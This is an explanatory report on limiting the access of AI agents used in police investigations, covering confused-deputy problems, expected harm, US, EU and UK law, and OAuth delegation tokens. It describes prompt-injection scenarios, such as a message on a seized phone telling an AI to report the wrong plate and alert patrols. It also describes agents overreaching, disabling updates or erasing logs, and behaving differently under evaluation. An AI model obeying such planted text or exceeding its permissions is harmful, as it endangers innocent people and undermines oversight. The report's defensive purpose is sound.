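# Least-privilege and security-by-design controls for AI agents used in police investigations

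## What a police AI agent does and how its access can cause harm

In an AI agent, a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with software tools. A language model on its own only produces text, but with tools it can search a database, open a file, fill in a form or send a message, and it can do several of these in a row without a person choosing each one. Police forces are starting to use agents to search records, read digital evidence, combine the findings and prepare the next step in an investigation.

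The harm such an agent can do depends heavily on what it has permission to access, as well as on how good the model is. Most of the ideas for limiting that permission come from computer security, where engineers have worked since at least the 1970s on the problem of programs that have more access than their tasks require.

### How an agent works

A chatbot answers a person's question, and the person decides what to do with the answer. A search box returns records for the person to read. Detectives in Anchorage, Alaska, use Closure, which is closer to a search box. It transcribes jail calls, labels images and makes a case's material searchable in one place, according to Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases*. The detective still uses the results of one step to carry out the next.

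In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". For example, a detective investigating three burglaries might ask an agent with five tools to find a vehicle linked to the crimes.

| Tool | What one use of it does | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Plate-reader search | Returns the times and places at which roadside cameras recorded a number plate | Exposes drivers' movements |
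| Police records search | Returns reports, names, addresses and past contacts with police | Exposes victims, witnesses and suspects |
| Seized-phone reader | Returns messages, photos and contacts from a phone that officers took from a suspect | Exposes the owner and everyone who wrote to the owner |
| Preservation-request drafter | Writes a request asking a phone company to keep data that it might otherwise delete | None until someone sends the request |
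| Patrol alert | Sends a vehicle's description to officers on the street | Officers may stop the car and whoever is in it |

The detective's request is the agent's goal. Software around the model passes it on with a description of each tool, and the model writes a plan: pull the three burglary reports for times and addresses, search plate reads near each address, and look for a plate that recurs. The agent then makes its first tool call (a single request to outside software), which searches the records system for the three report numbers. The model never accesses that system directly. As Willison describes it, the model requests an action, the surrounding software (the "harness") runs it, and the result goes back into the text that the model reads next. Many of the controls on an agent apply after the model requests an action and before the harness runs it.

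Suppose the plate search returns a grey van near two of the three addresses. The model reads this result and chooses the next step. It may look up the van's registered keeper in police records, then search the seized phone for the keeper's name. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance, and the detective never mentioned a keeper. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang call a system a workflow if programmers fix its path beforehand, and an agent if the model directs its own process and tool use. The loop stops when the task is complete or a stopping condition is met, such as a maximum number of rounds. A well-built agent can also pause to ask a person.

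An administrator can read a workflow's code and list every database it will need, but can't be sure which databases an agent will need until the work is under way. This makes it tempting to grant the agent wide access at the start to avoid interruptions later.

Roughly similar systems are on sale. TRULEO, a US vendor, says in a press release that its agents trace linked vehicles through plate-reader data and gather intelligence across police databases. The release includes customer praise but no test results. *Artificial Intelligence Application Approaches for Law Enforcement* (Bloedorn, Carlisle and colleagues, 2025), written for the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, outlines a concept for a fuller system. Its "AI Investigative Assistant" follows a case from an anonymous tip to an arrest, drafting subpoenas, search warrants and an arrest affidavit for an officer to review. The burglary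 agent goes further, because a patrol alert takes effect as soon as it is sent.

### Five ideas from computer security

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its present task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of eight design principles in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (excerpted in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). A program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, which can only reach as far as the program's permissions do. They also noted that when fewer programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine if someone misuses it. For the burglary agent, least privilege might mean access to plate reads within a few streets of three addresses on three nights, and no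 access to the rest of the city's reads for the year.

Security by design means building protections into a system's structure from the start, so that safety does not depend on users or the model behaving well. For example, if an agent has no tool for deleting records, developers do not need to instruct it not to delete them.

A program with wide permissions is a confused deputy when someone who lacks those permissions gets it to use them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns written code into something a machine can run, let users choose where to save debugging notes. It also kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so engineers gave it a licence to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When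 a user entered the billing file's name as the place for his debugging notes, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence, and the notes overwrote the billing file.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and its own licence, rather than to any single line of code. The compiler could not specify which authority it was using for a given file. Engineers first added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The compiler would then write its debugging notes only through a token that the user had supplied, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it. A police agent is in the same position as the compiler whenever it runs on a department-wide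 account while taking requests from one detective.

Another party can also confuse the agent through prompt injection, which happens when the agent reads material containing text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. David C compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Database engineers solved that problem by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. He therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks there is a good chance that nobody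 will ever fully fix the problem. Although this is a forecast about current designs rather than a proof, a department buying an agent today has to plan for it.

He concludes that designers should constrain what the system can do with safeguards that are not themselves language models. One such safeguard is a policy check, ordinary software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call under written rules. Hostile text may lead the model to request an informant's file, but it cannot change the rules the check applies to that request. Under two more of the 1975 principles, which Levchenko also reproduces, the check should refuse anything that no rule expressly permits and should examine every access afresh. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, because authority can change in the meantime. If the detective moves off the burglary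 case on Tuesday, an agent that has been running since Monday should lose its access the same day.

### Four causes of harm

Now suppose the department skips all of this and gives the agent every permission the department holds, because working out what each case needs is tedious. Beyond using the five tools, the agent could open informant files and sealed records, change or delete entries, send email in the department's name, and query the outside systems the department subscribes to. Bloedorn and colleagues point out that police data come from witnesses, legal orders, partner agencies and confidential sources, and that each source has its own restrictions on use. An agent with one all-purpose login would bypass those restrictions unless somebody had built them back in. Harm could then occur in four ways, which need separating because a control that stops one may not stop another.

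An officer may misuse the agent. Officers can already misuse police search tools without one: 404 Media, a news site, reports that a Wisconsin officer allegedly searched Flock, a commercial plate-reader network, to see whether his ex-girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic. An agent would make such misuse easier. In TRULEO's press release, an Arizona intelligence analyst praises the product for checking seven plates at once, which otherwise meant typing all seven into two different systems. With the five tools, the detective could ask where a former partner's car had been all month and get her address and her past reports to police in the same answer. If the agent had every permission, the request could also reach files that the detective's own login would refuse, the same problem as with Hardy's billing file. The agent could also remove evidence of the misuse. The Australian Signals Directorate's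 *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from six national cyber-security agencies, describes a hypothetical insider who asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

Least privilege keeps an officer from using the agent to get access he was never given. It does much less to stop a detective who is authorized to search license plates from looking up someone without a legitimate reason, because permissions alone don't distinguish that search from a proper one. Catching this misuse requires rules about the purpose of a search and someone to review the search records.

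Hostile text in the evidence is a different danger, because the detective is honest and the attacker has no login. The seized phone belongs to a suspect, and anyone who knew its number could have put text on it. A saved message might contain instructions for any AI system examining the phone to disregard the grey van, report a different plate and alert patrols. If the model follows them, the five tools are enough to send officers after a stranger's car. David C suggests estimating the damage by assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. By that measure, giving the agent every permission is like giving the suspect a logged-in police terminal, where he could delete the burglary reports or email himself the witness statements. An injected message will not always work, and its author would have to write it without seeing how the agent is set up. But the text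 is easy to write and can sit on a phone for months.

The model can also make harmful mistakes without any attacker. Suppose the first burglary report records when the householder came home and found the window broken, and the model treats this as the time of the break-in. It searches the wrong hour and finds a delivery van that is on that street every evening. The surname of the van's keeper matches a contact in the seized phone, so the van looks like a strong lead and the model sends the alert. Schluntz and Zhang warn of compounding errors of this kind. If each step were right 95 per cent of the time and errors were independent, ten steps in a row would all be right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10). Real steps are not independent, and a model sometimes detects its own mistakes, so the figure is only an illustration.

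Overreach differs slightly from error because the agent pursues the goal, but by means nobody intended. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running and switches off security updates to avoid restarts. If the burglary agent is asked to find a vehicle and gets few plate reads, it might search the phone's medical messages and family photographs for a mention of a car. With every permission, it might merge two people's records because they looked like duplicates, or send the preservation request before anyone has read it. Narrow access keeps mistakes of this kind out of the permanent record. It would not have protected the van driver, because each step that led to him used a tool the task needed. That mistake is most likely to be caught just before the alert goes out, when a person could still check the times.

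Finally, an attacker may take over one of the pieces of software around the model. Agents tend to have many of these, often from different suppliers. Suppose the burglary agent uses an outside company's mapping service to turn addresses into coordinates, and an intruder has altered that service. Unlike text on a phone, which has to work through the model, the altered service could query the records system directly if it shared the agent's credentials. The query would still go through any policy check in front of the records system, but it would carry the agent's valid identity, and the log would show an ordinary search. If the agent held every permission, the intruder would have the whole department's access, across every open case, until somebody noticed. If the mapping service held no credentials and received only the addresses it had to convert, the intruder would get only those addresses,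 though they would still reveal which houses and whose van the police are looking at.

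## The security and legal reasons for limiting access

The damage from a dishonest officer, a planted message, a model's mistake or a tampered mapping service depends on what the agent could reach at the time. These problems call for different remedies, but a department can reduce the damage from any of them by limiting the agent's access, without knowing which will happen. Data protection law also leads to similar limits, because police must be able to justify using a person's data even if nothing goes wrong.

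### Expected harm

Expected harm is the average loss that a risk would cause over many repetitions. For an agent, it is roughly p × n × h, where p is the chance of misuse (including mistakes), n is the number of records the agent can access or actions it can take, and h is the harm from each one.

Suppose a department holds 100,000 records, 60 of which relate to the three burglaries. Suppose also that each year there is a 2 per cent chance of an incident that exposes every record the agent can access, and that exposing each one does one unit of harm.

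| Set-up | Chance of misuse in a year | Records within reach | Expected harm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to every record | 2% | 100,000 | 2,000 units |
| Access to every record, with a model four times harder to misuse | 0.5% | 100,000 | 500 units |
| Access to the burglary records only | 2% | 60 | 1.2 units |

The figures are invented, but they show why engineers put so much weight on the middle factor. To get from 2,000 units to 1.2 by improving the model alone, developers would have to make misuse about 1,700 times less likely. They would also struggle to prove they had done it, whereas an administrator can check the figure of 60 by counting. By a common statistical rule of thumb, developers would need some 250,000 years of agent operation without an incident to be 95 per cent confident that misuse was that rare.

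The sum is crude, partly because it treats every record as equally harmful if exposed. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 records are informants' files, and exposing each would do 10,000 units of harm, compared with 1 unit for each other record. Those 20 files would account for about two-thirds of the total possible harm. A department without time to work out narrow permissions for every case could therefore start by blocking the agent's access to the few files that would do the most harm if exposed.

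The calculation also describes the risk from a thief who takes everything better than the risk from an officer who wants one person's record. The Wisconsin officer in 404 Media's report was allegedly interested in a single driver. Narrow access would keep such an officer from the driver's record only if it was not among the 60, and he could get it included by inventing a case around her street. He would at least have to lie to get the record, which is some deterrent and leaves a trace.

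The factors also affect each other. A bigger store of records attracts more attackers, so cutting n probably lowers p. But if a department cuts access so far that the agent keeps failing, officers may paste the evidence into an unsupervised tool, which would raise p again.

The same reasoning applies to actions. An agent that misreads one report could cause dozens of wrongful stops if it can alert every patrol in the city, but it could not cause any if it can only draft requests.

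### The six-agency guidance

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the fullest official advice on agents so far. The partners were the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry in general. It creates no legal duties and its scenarios are hypothetical, so its authority rests on the agencies' expertise rather than on published tests or any police deployment.

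The agencies sort the risks into five groups, starting with privilege. In their example, an organisation reviews a purchasing agent's broad permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool then gains the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look normal, as they would with the tampered mapping service.

Design and configuration risks come from decisions people make when setting up the system. For example, an agent might check its permissions at start-up and then rely on the stored result, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted in 1975. If the organisation has also failed to separate its agents from one another, an intruder who gets into one can move on to the next.

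Behaviour risks include unintended shortcuts, misread instructions, deception, and manipulation by attackers. The agencies warn that a model may act differently during evaluation, which would make a good test result less reassuring. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and suppliers. If one agent makes up a detail and passes it on, the next may treat it as fact, so every later search could rely on a guess about when a burglary happened. The agencies' last group, accountability, covers decisions to which several agents contribute and nobody can work out afterwards which of them went wrong.

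These groups overlap a good deal. The purchasing agent could illustrate three of them because it has too much access, depends on a weak component and leaves misleading logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. They recommend limiting permissions to exact resources, operations and time periods, checking authorisation again at each request, and barring agents from changing their own privileges.

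The two pieces of their advice that matter most for police are that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A department can follow the first by building a narrow agent, but the second is much harder to follow in police work.

### Are any police records non-sensitive?

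The burglary agent fails the second test with nearly every tool it has, because the reports, license plate reads and seized phone all expose people's private lives. If a police department followed the advice strictly, it could use agents for little more than shift rosters, training material and questions about published law.

Other parts of the guidance support a looser reading. For high-stakes actions, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval as well as agreement among several agents, and they want credentials for high-impact actions issued only when needed. This advice suggests that agents can sometimes be used for important work. The agencies also tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and widen an agent's scope as evaluation allows.

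Even on a looser reading of the guidance, the agencies want organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until testing methods and standards mature. A department that gives an agent live case files today is going further than this advice supports. It may have good reasons, but it should record them instead of claiming to comply.

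Scoring the sensitivity of the data separately from the risk of the task would help, because one is often high when the other is low. Transcribing a jail call involves a private conversation, but if the agent can only read that one recording and write a transcript, the most likely failure is a wrong word, which a detective can check by listening. A patrol alert that contains little more than the description of a van can lead armed officers to stop a family.

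The argument for using agents on police records is that they could examine evidence nobody has time to read. If the seized phone holds 40,000 messages and a detective spends ten seconds on each, reading them takes about 111 hours, or nearly three working weeks. Few departments would spend that long on a burglary, so the messages would go unread, including any that would clear the van driver. A full account of expected harm has to include the crimes that stay unsolved and the innocent people who stay under suspicion when evidence goes unread. The *Landscape Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Criminal Justice System* (2025), which the US Department of Justice hosts in its research library, lists support for investigations as a potential benefit of the technology rather than a measured one, and there is still little evidence from police use of agents.

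Supporters can also argue that a ban would not keep AI agents away from case material. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *National Task Force Releases New Framework to Help Criminal Justice Agencies* (2026), criminal justice staff increasingly use general-purpose chatbots and agents for research and drafting. The task force wants agencies to adopt a specific policy on using these tools for case-related work. If officers would otherwise use their personal chatbot accounts, a controlled agent may well be safer.

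These arguments support giving an agent access to the phone in this case, but not to the department's other 99,940 police records. Most of the unread material belongs to a case that is already open, so narrow access gives up little of the benefit. The main exception is the search for links between cases, such as a fourth burglary that a neighbouring district filed under another name. A detective could handle that by requesting one month of burglary reports across both districts, with informant files still off limits. Some of the work does not need an agent. The six agencies advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, and a fixed workflow can transcribe calls or search a phone for a number plate while accessing only the data its programmers chose.

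The case for using agents is therefore strongest when they only read evidence from one investigation, and it weakens as they gain the power to search more widely or take action.

### What the law requires

A police department has to meet both security and legal requirements when it gives an agent access to data. The security requirements address what could go wrong, while much of the law concerns whether police should use the data at all. An agent in a well-sealed computing environment might be very unlikely to leak a phone's contents, but reading all of them could still be unlawful if the investigation needed only one week of messages. In other cases, a force has every right to hold a record but protects it badly.

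In the United States, the main security rules for shared police data are in the FBI's *CJIS Security Policy* (2024), updated to version 6.1 in June 2026. The policy protects criminal justice information, the data supplied by the shared systems that the FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) division runs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal security standards, is developing security controls for AI agents in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. Federal agencies have separate rules for high-impact AI.

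European police are subject to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for certain police systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has just changed the timetable for those duties. In the United Kingdom, the relevant law is Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | What it leaves unclear for agents |
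|---|---|---|---|
| FBI CJIS Security Policy, version 6.1 | Agencies and contractors with access to criminal justice information | Enforced access rules and least privilege | Whether a "task" is one search, one case or a detective's whole job |
| NIST control overlays for agents | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Which standard controls will change for agents, and how |
| European Union Law Enforcement Directive | Member states, whose national laws bind police and prosecutors | Specified purposes, no excessive data, protection by design, security | How narrowly to define the purpose when the agent picks its own searches |
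| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI systems | Human oversight and other safeguards from 2 December 2027 | Whether a general investigative agent counts as high-risk |
| UK Data Protection Act 2018, Part 3 | Police and other law-enforcement bodies, and companies that process data for them | Duties close to those in the directive | How much of a database an agent may search to find a few relevant records |

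### United States: the CJIS policy and NIST's overlays

Two of the FBI's controls apply directly to what an agent can access. AC-3, "access enforcement", requires an agency to enforce the access decisions it has approved. A policy check outside the model meets this requirement much better than an instruction in the agent's prompt. AC-6, "least privilege", limits access to what is "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". This limit also applies to software acting for a user.

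How much an agent can access under least privilege depends on how the department defines its task. A department could define the task as investigating crime and give a detective's agent everything she may open, or define it as investigating one burglary and limit the agent to 60 records. The explanatory text in the FBI policy somewhat favors the narrower definition. It refers to "specific duties" and advises agencies to consider creating extra roles and accounts where least privilege requires them. But it doesn't advise them to set permissions case by case, and an auditor used to job-wide roles for human staff might accept the same for an agent.

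The policy's deadlines also suit people better than software. Account managers must be notified within one day when a user's need to know changes. An agency must disable an account within a week if it no longer belongs to anyone, and within 30 minutes of discovering that its user directly threatens the data. An agent making one query a second could make 1,800 in those 30 minutes and 86,400 in a day. A department could meet every deadline and still lose a large part of its records, so agents' permissions need to expire automatically.

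A contract called the Security Addendum binds vendors to the policy when they run a criminal justice system or connect to the FBI's. The addendum requires security "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of harm" from loss, misuse or unauthorised access, a standard it takes from a White House budget office circular. This is close to the expected-harm calculation, and it gives a police department contractual grounds to ask a vendor why its agent needs a particular database.

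The wording of AC-3 and AC-6 comes from version 6.0, dated December 2024, and the June update seems to have left it unchanged. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) lists no rewording of either control among the approved changes, although training for ordinary users must now cover both. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *News Updates* page does report stronger requirements for privileged accounts, such as administrators' logins. Running an agent on one of those accounts would be a bad idea under either version.

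Agencies need to meet AC-3 and AC-6 now, because both are among the highest-priority CJIS controls. According to SaltyCloud's *CJIS Security Policy* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, auditors have been able to sanction breaches of these controls since October 2024, and an agency can lose its CJIS services over serious or unresolved failures. Knox Systems, another vendor, states in *The Complete CJIS Compliance Checklist for Agencies and Vendors* (2026) that FBI audits will follow the older version 5.9.5 until 31 March 2027, but it also treats the highest-priority controls as already enforceable.

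The policy covers only criminal justice information, which leaves a gap that matters for investigations. It applies to a criminal history obtained through the FBI's systems, but not to the photographs on a suspect's phone or most of the data a commercial plate-reader network collects, because these did not come from those systems. A department could comply fully with the policy and still give its AI agent unrestricted access to those photographs and plate-reader data.

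NIST's overlays may eventually fill in some of the detail. SP 800-53 is the federal catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adapts it to a particular technology by selecting and changing controls, adding guidance and setting values that the catalogue leaves open. The catalogue matters to local police because the FBI rebuilt its CJIS policy on it. SaltyCloud counts 18 of the catalogue's 20 control families in the current policy. In its example of how the two differ, NIST tells organisations to choose a limit on failed logins, while the FBI sets it at five within 15 minutes. An overlay for agents could lead to similar limits, perhaps on how many records an agent may retrieve before a person has to check.

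NIST's security guidance for AI agents is still some way off. *COSAiS Use Cases* describes one overlay for single agents and another for several agents working together, in both cases with limited human supervision. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. It renamed the project in October 2026 because an executive order now directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project page listed no draft for either kind of agent that month, so police departments buying agents now have to interpret the general controls themselves.

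### European Union: purpose, necessity and oversight

The Law Enforcement Directive comes closest to a legal rule of least privilege for data. Under Article 4, police must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and the data must be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" for those purposes. The police body in charge of the data must be able to show that it complies. Article 4 also sets a purpose limitation rule, under which police may reuse data for a different law-enforcement purpose only if the law authorises it and the reuse is necessary and proportionate.

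Suppose officers seize the phone to investigate the burglaries, and the agent finds a message in which the owner's cousin offers to sell cannabis. Using the message to open a drugs inquiry into the cousin would be a new purpose, which the police would have to justify. A detective who looked only for messages about a van would probably not have seen the offer. An agent that reads everything will often find such messages, and each one will tempt the police to use data they had no reason to look for.

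How well the rule works depends on how specifically the force states its purpose. "Identifying the vehicle used in three burglaries on these dates" would cover far fewer searches than "preventing and detecting crime", which would cover almost any. Article 8 helps a little by requiring national law to specify the objectives of processing, the data to be processed and the purposes. But legislators write for whole categories of police work and will not settle whether an agent should search one street or the entire city.

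Some of the data on a phone is subject to stricter rules. Article 10 allows police to process certain categories only where "strictly necessary" and with safeguards. These categories are data on health, sex life, political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, and biometric data used to identify someone. This limit is difficult to apply to an agent that has to read a message to find out what it is about. Searching by date, contact or number plate first would keep at least some of that material away from the model. Article 6 adds that police should, as far as possible, distinguish between suspects, convicted people, victims and others such as witnesses. An agent that combines several databases into one summary could easily lose those labels and list victims alongside suspects without distinguishing them.

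Article 20 of the European Union directive requires police to put these principles into practice by building safeguards such as data minimisation into a system, both when they choose it and while they run it. They must take account of cost, the state of the art, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. By default, the system should process only the data that each specific purpose requires, which limits both how much data police collect and how accessible the data are. It would be hard to defend an agent that is connected to every database until officers disconnect the ones they don't need.

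Under Article 29, police must assess security risks and then take measures that include limiting authorised users to the personal data their authorisation covers. An agent that acts as a confused deputy on a department-wide login defeats this measure. Neither article mentions AI agents, but both still apply to them because the directive covers automated processing of any kind. The directive also restricts decisions made solely by automated means, which could include a patrol alert that no officer has read, and sets rules on logs.

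The AI Act regulates systems according to their use. Its list of high-risk law-enforcement uses includes tools for evaluating the reliability of evidence and tools for profiling people during an investigation. The Act uses the directive's definition of profiling, which covers automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person such as "behaviour, location or movements". An agent that only retrieves burglary reports would probably fall outside the list, but one that also works out the van keeper's evening routine from months of plate reads has a good chance of falling within it. Because the same product could do both, a supplier that sells it for general investigative work would be unwise to assume that it escapes the high-risk rules.

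The EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers need to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting its output too readily, and be able to reject a result or stop the system. Police forces using such a system must assign this job to people with suitable training and authority. The Act does not specify which databases an agent may search. Oversight cannot fully replace such limits, because if a supervisor stops an agent halfway through searching a phone, the force still has the information the agent has already found.

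These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amending regulation has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* names law enforcement among the uses affected and explains that technical standards and official guidelines were not ready. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those sections include the oversight duties. Until then, European police using an agent must follow the directive's rules and the parts of the AI Act that already apply, such as its ban on predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime.

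### United Kingdom: Part 3 of the Data Protection Act

Parliament passed Part 3 to put the directive into UK law and kept it after the country left the EU, so its main duties are much the same as the directive's. Section 36 covers the purposes of processing and applies a similar test when police want to reuse data for another law-enforcement purpose. Section 37 prohibits excessive data, and section 57 requires a force to ensure that its systems by default process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. Section 40 requires appropriate security, and section 66 requires security measures that match the risks.

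Section 57 places its duty on the force as the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use the data. The company supplying an agent is usually a "processor" with security duties of its own, but the force remains responsible even if it keeps the company's standard settings. If the product connects to the intelligence database, custody records and body-camera footage when installed, the force has to decide which of those connections a burglary inquiry needs and have the others switched off before a detective uses the agent.

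## Whose authority the agent acts under

An agent has no rank or caseload, so a police force must let it act under someone's authority before it can open a record. The force can give the agent one account that serves every detective, let it log in as the detective using it, or give it a separate identity and record which detective it is working for. This choice affects how much an officer, an attacker or an agent making an error can access, and whether anyone can later work out who made a particular search.

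### Three ways to give an agent access

| Design | What it permits | What its records show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Everything that any of its users might need | The agent's account made the search | An officer obtains files that her own login would refuse |
| Officer's own login | Everything the officer may open, on all her cases | The officer made the search | Nobody can tell her searches from the agent's, and a planted message can exploit all her access |
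| Separate identity acting for the officer | Only what the officer's rights, the agent's rights and the case all allow | The agent made the search for a named officer | An out-of-date case list or a carelessly broad permission lets too much through |

A service account belongs to a piece of software instead of a person. Running the agent under one is the quickest option to set up, because the vendor connects the product once and nobody has to change anything when a detective joins or leaves. But the account needs every permission that any detective's use of the agent requires. If homicide detectives use the agent to read informants' files, the account needs access to those files, and the agent keeps that access when it works for a burglary detective.

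This makes the agent a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. The records system receives a request from an account with permission to open informants' files, so it opens the file. It cannot refuse the burglary detective, because nothing in the request identifies her. It would help if the vendor made the harness check her permissions before passing on each request. But the records system still could not enforce her limits itself, so one missed check in the vendor's software could expose everything the account can open.

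A shared account is reasonable for a narrow job that is the same whoever is on shift. For example, a workflow that transcribes every new jail call needs to read one folder of recordings and write to one folder of transcripts.

Using the detective's login solves the informant problem, since the agent cannot open any file that she cannot. But it also gives the agent access to her email and every other case she is working on. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post based partly on public comments, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo call credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts", although they say it has quickly become common with agents. They object mainly because it destroys accountability. If the log shows that the detective searched for a former partner's car at 2 a.m., she can blame the agent, and if the agent did make the search, she may be unable to prove it.

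*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the receiving system cannot tell the agent from the officer, while under delegation the agent keeps its own identity and acts as her representative. Impersonation does not require her password, because a server can issue a credential in her name that works for one system for a few minutes. Such a credential would prevent much of the excess access, but the log would still show only her name.

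The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have a separate identity, with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted registry. They also want systems to refuse any agent or key that the registry does not list.

### How delegation works

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to a user's account in another. For example, a traveller can let a calendar service read her flight bookings without giving it her airline password. A server that issues permissions gives the calendar service a token, a small piece of data that sets out what the service may do.

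*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this system to agents. One token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, refers to both and sets the limits and expiry time of the agent's authority. The user signs it, so a third party can confirm that she granted the permission. The paper presents no evidence from a deployment, but most of the design relies on technology that organisations already use.

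Suppose the burglary detective signs in at 10:00 to her force's authorisation server, the software that issues tokens. The agent must also prove its identity with its own key. Jones and colleagues warn that if the server skips this check, a thief with one stolen token could trade it for others.

The detective then selects the burglary case, and the server checks the case-management system to confirm that she is assigned to it. RFC 8693 leaves rules like this to each organisation, but it provides an optional "may_act" field that identifies who may act for a given person. The server can use this field to refuse an agent that the force has not approved for her.

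If both checks succeed, the harness sends the server the detective's token and the agent's token, and specifies the system and actions it is requesting. The server returns a new token that identifies the detective as the person represented and the agent as the current "actor". The force should configure the server to reject any request that includes only the detective's token, because a token issued on that basis would let the agent impersonate the detective rather than act as the detective's delegate.

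The harness should also request a separate token for each system. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, a request that lists several systems and several rights is a request for every right at every system. If the agent needs to read police reports and write a draft preservation request, a combined token would also let it write to police reports.

At every tool call, the policy check confirms that the token is genuine, is meant for this system, has not expired and covers the requested action. The check also needs to establish which records belong to the case. An ordinary OAuth permission is a short label such as "read reports", which is too coarse to limit an agent to 60 of 100,000 records. NIST points to a newer specification, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more detailed permissions. A force could also put the case number in the token and have the policy check look up the case's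 records.

Someone still has to define the case's limits. South and colleagues suggest that a user could describe them in plain language, have a language model turn them into formal rules, and then review the rules. They acknowledge that the user might miss an error in the rules, and that prompt injection could lead the model to make them too broad. A police force can avoid most of this risk because its case-management system already holds the report numbers, addresses and dates. Ordinary software can copy these into the rules, and a supervisor can approve any additions.

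Tokens can also be stolen. Many are "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who has them. If the harness sent one to the altered mapping service described earlier, the intruder could use it until it expired. NIST recommends tokens that work only if the sender also proves that it holds a secret key. The harness should also keep tokens out of the text the model reads, so that a message on the seized phone cannot trick the model into repeating one.

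The examples in RFC 8693 include a token that lasts one minute and another that lasts an hour. If the force chooses 15 minutes, a token issued at 10:00 expires at 10:15, and the server issues a new one only after checking the detective's assignment again. These repeated checks are particularly useful for long jobs. According to South and colleagues, a key requirement behind OAuth was that access could continue after the user had left. That would let the agent work through the phone for ten hours overnight with nobody watching it. With 15-minute tokens, the server would check the assignment 40 times before morning.

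Some older records systems may accept only a username and password. A force could put a gateway in front of such a system to check the agent's token and then log in through a service account. The gateway would limit access only if agents could not reach the service account directly, because direct access would give them the same excessive access as before.

### Calculating what the agent may do

An agent may take an action only if the officer's rights, the agent's rights and the case's scope all allow it, and only until its time runs out. In mathematical notation, its effective permission E before the expiry time is:

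E = O ∩ A ∩ C

O is the set of things the officer may do, A is the set of things the force allows this agent to do for anyone, and C is the set of things the case requires. Each item combines an action with a record, such as "read the second burglary report". The symbol ∩ means "intersection", so E contains only the items in all three sets. After the expiry time, E is empty.

Suppose the burglary case has 60 records. Two are sealed juvenile records that the detective may not open. Three are medical reports on a victim, which the detective may read but the force bars every agent from reading. The agent can therefore read the other 55.

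| Request | Officer's rights | Agent's rights | Case scope | Token still valid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the second burglary report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Open a sealed juvenile record in the case | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Read the victim's medical report | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Search for a former partner's car | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
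| Read the second burglary report at 10:20 without renewing the token | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

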